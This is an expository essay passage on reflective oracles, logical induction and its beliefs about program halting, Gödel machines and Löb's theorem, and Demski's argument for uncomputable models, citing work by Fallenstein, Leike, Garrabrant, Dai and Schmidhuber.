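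A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each question consists of a program, which may toss coins, and a number p. The oracle answers "yes" if the program outputs 1 with a probability above p, and "no" if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may choose its answer at random.

The random answers prevent the usual contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite. If the oracle answered "yes" more than half the time, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always have answered "no". Answering "no" more than half the time leads to a similar contradiction. But if the oracle answers "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and both answers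 are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can satisfy these conditions for every program at once.

Such an oracle lets an agent choose between two actions with a single question. Suppose utility ranges from 0 to 1, and the expected utility is 0.8 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 0. The agent describes a program that works out the consequences of both actions and outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + (0.8 − 0.6)/2 = 0.6. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The agent never has to simulate the other players itself, so there is no infinite regress.

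In Matching Pennies, two agents of this kind each play heads half the time. In general, such agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. Game theorists usually assume that players can randomise, but here the players are ordinary parts of the world and the randomness comes from the oracle.

The 2015 definition only covers programs that halt with probability one. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein extended it in 2016 to programs that may run forever. When a program might give no output, the oracle divides the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1 in some way that is consistent with all its other answers. An agent with such an oracle does not need to separate total programs from partial ones, because every program on its list provides a probability.

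Leike and his co-authors used this to build a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all the programs that can consult the oracle. Such a program can produce the agent's own choices, so the agent's hypotheses include agents of its own kind. Game theorists call this a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives some probability to what the others actually do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) illustrates learning from experience with a rock-paper-scissors player who has noticed that the opponent usually chooses rock, and so chooses paper. Players who learn in this way and have a grain of truth eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium.

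Putnam's construction also fails against such an agent. Suppose an adversary asks the oracle whether the agent gives a 1 a probability above one half, and always writes the digit that the agent considers less likely. The adversary is one of the agent's hypotheses, so the agent's predictions converge, with probability one, to the true probabilities. Whenever the agent's probability is not exactly one half, the adversary's digit is certain and the prediction is off by at least one half, which convergence allows only finitely often. From then on the agent's probability is exactly one half, the oracle answers at random, and the adversary does no better than it would by flipping a coin.

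No program can implement a reflective oracle, even one that tosses coins. The oracle always answers, even about programs that run forever, and it is right about every program that halts. If a program could do this, we could use it to list total programs for all the computable 0/1 functions, which the diagonal argument rules out. A program can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit, but not all, because an oracle's free choices can encode any information. Dai's argument still applies to an agent that uses an oracle a program can approximate, because Hutter's theorem then applies to the agent's prior.

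Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that contains the agent, and the class includes every computable universe. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When an agent that predicts its own actions plays against a copy of itself, it can treat its choice as evidence about what the copy will do, and cooperate. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues describe defect because they consider only what an action causes.

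The prior even favours such reasoning. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent expects some similarity from the start.

All these results require every player to use the same oracle, which is their weak point. When a program's probability is exactly p, different oracles may answer differently, so players with different oracles may be unable to predict each other. The 2025 paper on grains of truth concedes that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify for real-world agents.

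### A market in mathematical statements

To choose between the two greenhouses, the agent needs a degree of belief that a particular program halts, and none of these hypothesis classes provides one. Standard probability theory does not help, because it requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real agent that has not yet calculated the digit needs to be able to give it a probability of about 10 per cent.

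Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe an agent that can do this and is still a program. They treat its probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 per cent. The market works as follows:

- A program publishes more and more theorems. On day n, for example, it may publish everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.
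- Each day, the agent sets a price for every statement.
- Traders look at the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. Each trader is a program whose running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n.
- A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains do not. To value its shares, we consider every way of labelling statements true or false that respects the theorems so far and the meanings of "and", "or" and "not".

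The agent is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits its prices. Suppose it always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share a day, and once the theorem appears, each share brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. The trader's gains grow without limit, so this agent is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two statements is true, but prove neither one. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 together and are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only on a proof, prices would merely estimate what is provable. In this market, the probabilities of a statement and its negation must instead add up to one in the limit, even if neither has a proof.

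Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can be a logical inductor. The program can list all the traders because each has a time limit, as with the polynomial-time functions. For each trader and each of a series of budgets, it makes a version of the trader that can't lose more than that budget. It then combines all these versions into one large trader, giving them smaller and smaller weights. On day n it searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 1/2^n, whichever statements turn out to be true. The large trader's total gain is therefore at most $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, that total would be unlimited, so no trader can exploit it.

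Such prices exist because traders must react gradually to changes in price. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would stop it from trading. But if its orders must vary continuously with the price, they pass through zero at some price, where it neither buys nor sells. This price replaces the coin toss that a reflective oracle would use.

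### What the market learns about halting

Each price converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting price is 1 for every theorem and 0 for everything that the axioms refute. A much simpler program could achieve that by waiting for proofs, but a logical inductor learns patterns before the proofs arrive. If an efficient program writes down one theorem a day, the probability that the inductor gives each day's theorem on that day tends to 1, even if each proof takes ten times as long as the last.

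This has direct consequences for halting. Suppose an efficient program produces an endless sequence of programs with their inputs, one a day:

| If every program in the sequence | then the inductor's probability on day n |
|---|---|
| halts | that the nth program halts tends to 1 |
| provably never halts | that the nth program halts tends to 0 |
| never halts, whether or not there is a proof | that the nth program halts within f(n) steps tends to 0, for any computable function f |

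The first result follows from the theorem about patterns, because a record of a halting program's run proves that it halts. The last result follows in the same way, because even if no proof shows that a program runs forever, the axioms can prove that it is still running after f(n) steps. The function f can grow extremely fast, since the inductor only has to write down the claim, not run the program.

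If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that the 215-state machine runs forever. A logical inductor that relies on ZF still comes to expect that the machine will not halt within any time limit that a program can calculate from the date. But a logical inductor never becomes certain of a statement that its axioms don't prove, so its probability that the machine runs forever stays below 1, even in the limit. Some probability remains on models of ZF in which the machine "halts" at a nonstandard step.

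Totality is harder still, because an inductor can learn to expect that a program halts on each input in turn and still give a low probability to the claim that it halts on every input. Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that this is hard to avoid. Their result covers any computable method that revises its probabilities and becomes sure, in the limit, of every true Π1 claim, such as "this program never halts on this input". Given some plausible consistency conditions, such a method must end up with arbitrarily low probabilities for some true Π2 claims, a class that includes claims of the form "this program is total".

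A logical inductor can also predict observations. We can extend its language with symbols for the digits of an unknown stream, without adding any axioms about them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its limiting probabilities for the stream strictly dominate the Solomonoff prior. A single program can therefore work towards beliefs about both mathematics and the world, although, like any program's, its probabilities on any given day are computable.

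The greenhouses show a further limitation of the criterion, which does not force the inductor to trust the box even if the inductor can read its answers. Suppose the axioms cannot prove that the second program runs forever. A trader that followed the box's answers and kept betting on "never halts" in such cases could never rule out losing every bet. Its possible losses would be unlimited, so it would not count as exploiting the market. The inductor might still trust the box, because it gives some probability to every statement that its axioms don't refute, including the statement that the box is always right.

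Even where the theorems apply, they don't specify when the inductor's beliefs become good. It would still satisfy the criterion if we replaced all its prices with zeros on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm wastes resources, has poor bounds on how fast it converges and does not make decisions. The algorithm proves that a program can have reasonable beliefs about questions it cannot settle, but it doesn't guarantee that those beliefs will be good by the date someone has to launch a greenhouse.

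### Choosing by proof

Dai's bet on busy beaver numbers showed that an agent can sometimes prove one option is worth more than another without calculating either value. He thought an agent could do this even with a prior that no program can compute.

Suppose an agent believes that it will rain tomorrow with probability Ω. It cannot calculate Ω to any accuracy it likes, but it can prove that Ω is positive, and so that a bet that pays £2 if it rains is worth more than one that pays £1. But if the alternative is a certain payment that matches the bet's value to a thousand digits, the agent's axioms may not be enough to prove which is larger. Dai recognised that his agent would face such choices and said it would need a theory of mathematical uncertainty, which he did not have. Logical induction, published seven years later, is a partial answer.

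The Gödel machine, another idea of Schmidhuber's, also chooses by proof. According to *Gödel Machines*, it starts with an initial program, a formal goal, and axioms that describe its hardware and its own code. Part of the program searches for proofs. As soon as the machine proves that a change to its code would be useful, it makes the change, which may replace the proof search itself. Schmidhuber argues that each change is the best available, because the machine must first prove that changing now is better than continuing to search.

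The guarantee covers only improvements whose usefulness the machine can prove. Programmers constantly adopt faster methods because they did well in tests, and some of these are improvements. Dai thought for this reason that a machine should look for *likely* improvements as well as provable ones. Schmidhuber plays down the limitation in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, where he claims that if no provably useful change exists, humans will not find one either. That is true only if "finding" a change includes proving that it helps.

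Dai and Schmidhuber also disagreed about the machine's axioms for its environment. Schmidhuber held that any prior assumption can go into the axioms, since otherwise scientists could not write papers about it. Dai replied that nobody knows how to formalise the assumption that the world probably has a short mathematical description. Any formal version leaves out some descriptions, by the argument from Berry's paradox.

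A machine that acts on proofs may also struggle to approve a successor that does the same. To trust the successor in general, it would have to prove that whatever its axioms prove is true. By Löb's theorem, its axioms, if consistent, can prove "if S is provable from these axioms, then S is true" only when they already prove S. A logical inductor gains a weaker kind of trust from experience. For any computable function f, the probability it assigns to the axioms leading to no contradiction within f(n) characters tends to 1 as n grows.

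An agent can use proofs to choose hypotheses as well as actions. It can search through the proofs in ZF and admit a program once it finds a proof that the program is total. If ZF's proofs of totality are sound, the agent never admits a partial program. The admitted programs form a list, so the diagonal argument gives a computable function that the list omits. We can write a program for this function. If we trust ZF, we know the program is total, but ZF cannot prove this. The agent misses very little of practical interest, since ZF proves that every primitive recursive program is total, along with many that take far longer to run.

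### Stable objects

Demski's essay *The Importance of Uncomputable Models* argues that both people and computers benefit from models with "holes", or meaningful questions that no computation can settle for certain. He assumes that human reasoning is computable, and his argument doesn't involve aliens or oracles.

No simulation can show that a stable object, such as a bubble, will keep returning to the same state forever. The same is true of a grasshopper, whose metabolism keeps correcting for changes. Demski concludes that people see the world through an uncomputable model.

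This would make everyday thinking extremely hard, but it isn't. Demski thinks this is because people rarely tackle the difficult question. They assume that what has been stable so far will stay stable, and learn from the exceptions. Often they don't know the underlying processes, and try to work out what kind could produce the stability they see.

A program can check whether an object settles *quickly*, which is usually what matters. Demski still defends the uncomputable version, whether the object ever settles, because one general claim can replace a great many simulations. For example, a pendulum with friction loses energy as long as it moves, so it comes to rest from any starting position. This argument covers infinitely many cases without any simulation.

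The saving comes from reasoning about a general statement, which a program can do. The pendulum's laws are computable, and so is the proof that it comes to rest. For most objects, the unlimited claim is also false, since bubbles pop and grasshoppers die. People rely instead on the limited claim that a bubble will recover from a light breath of air within a second or so.
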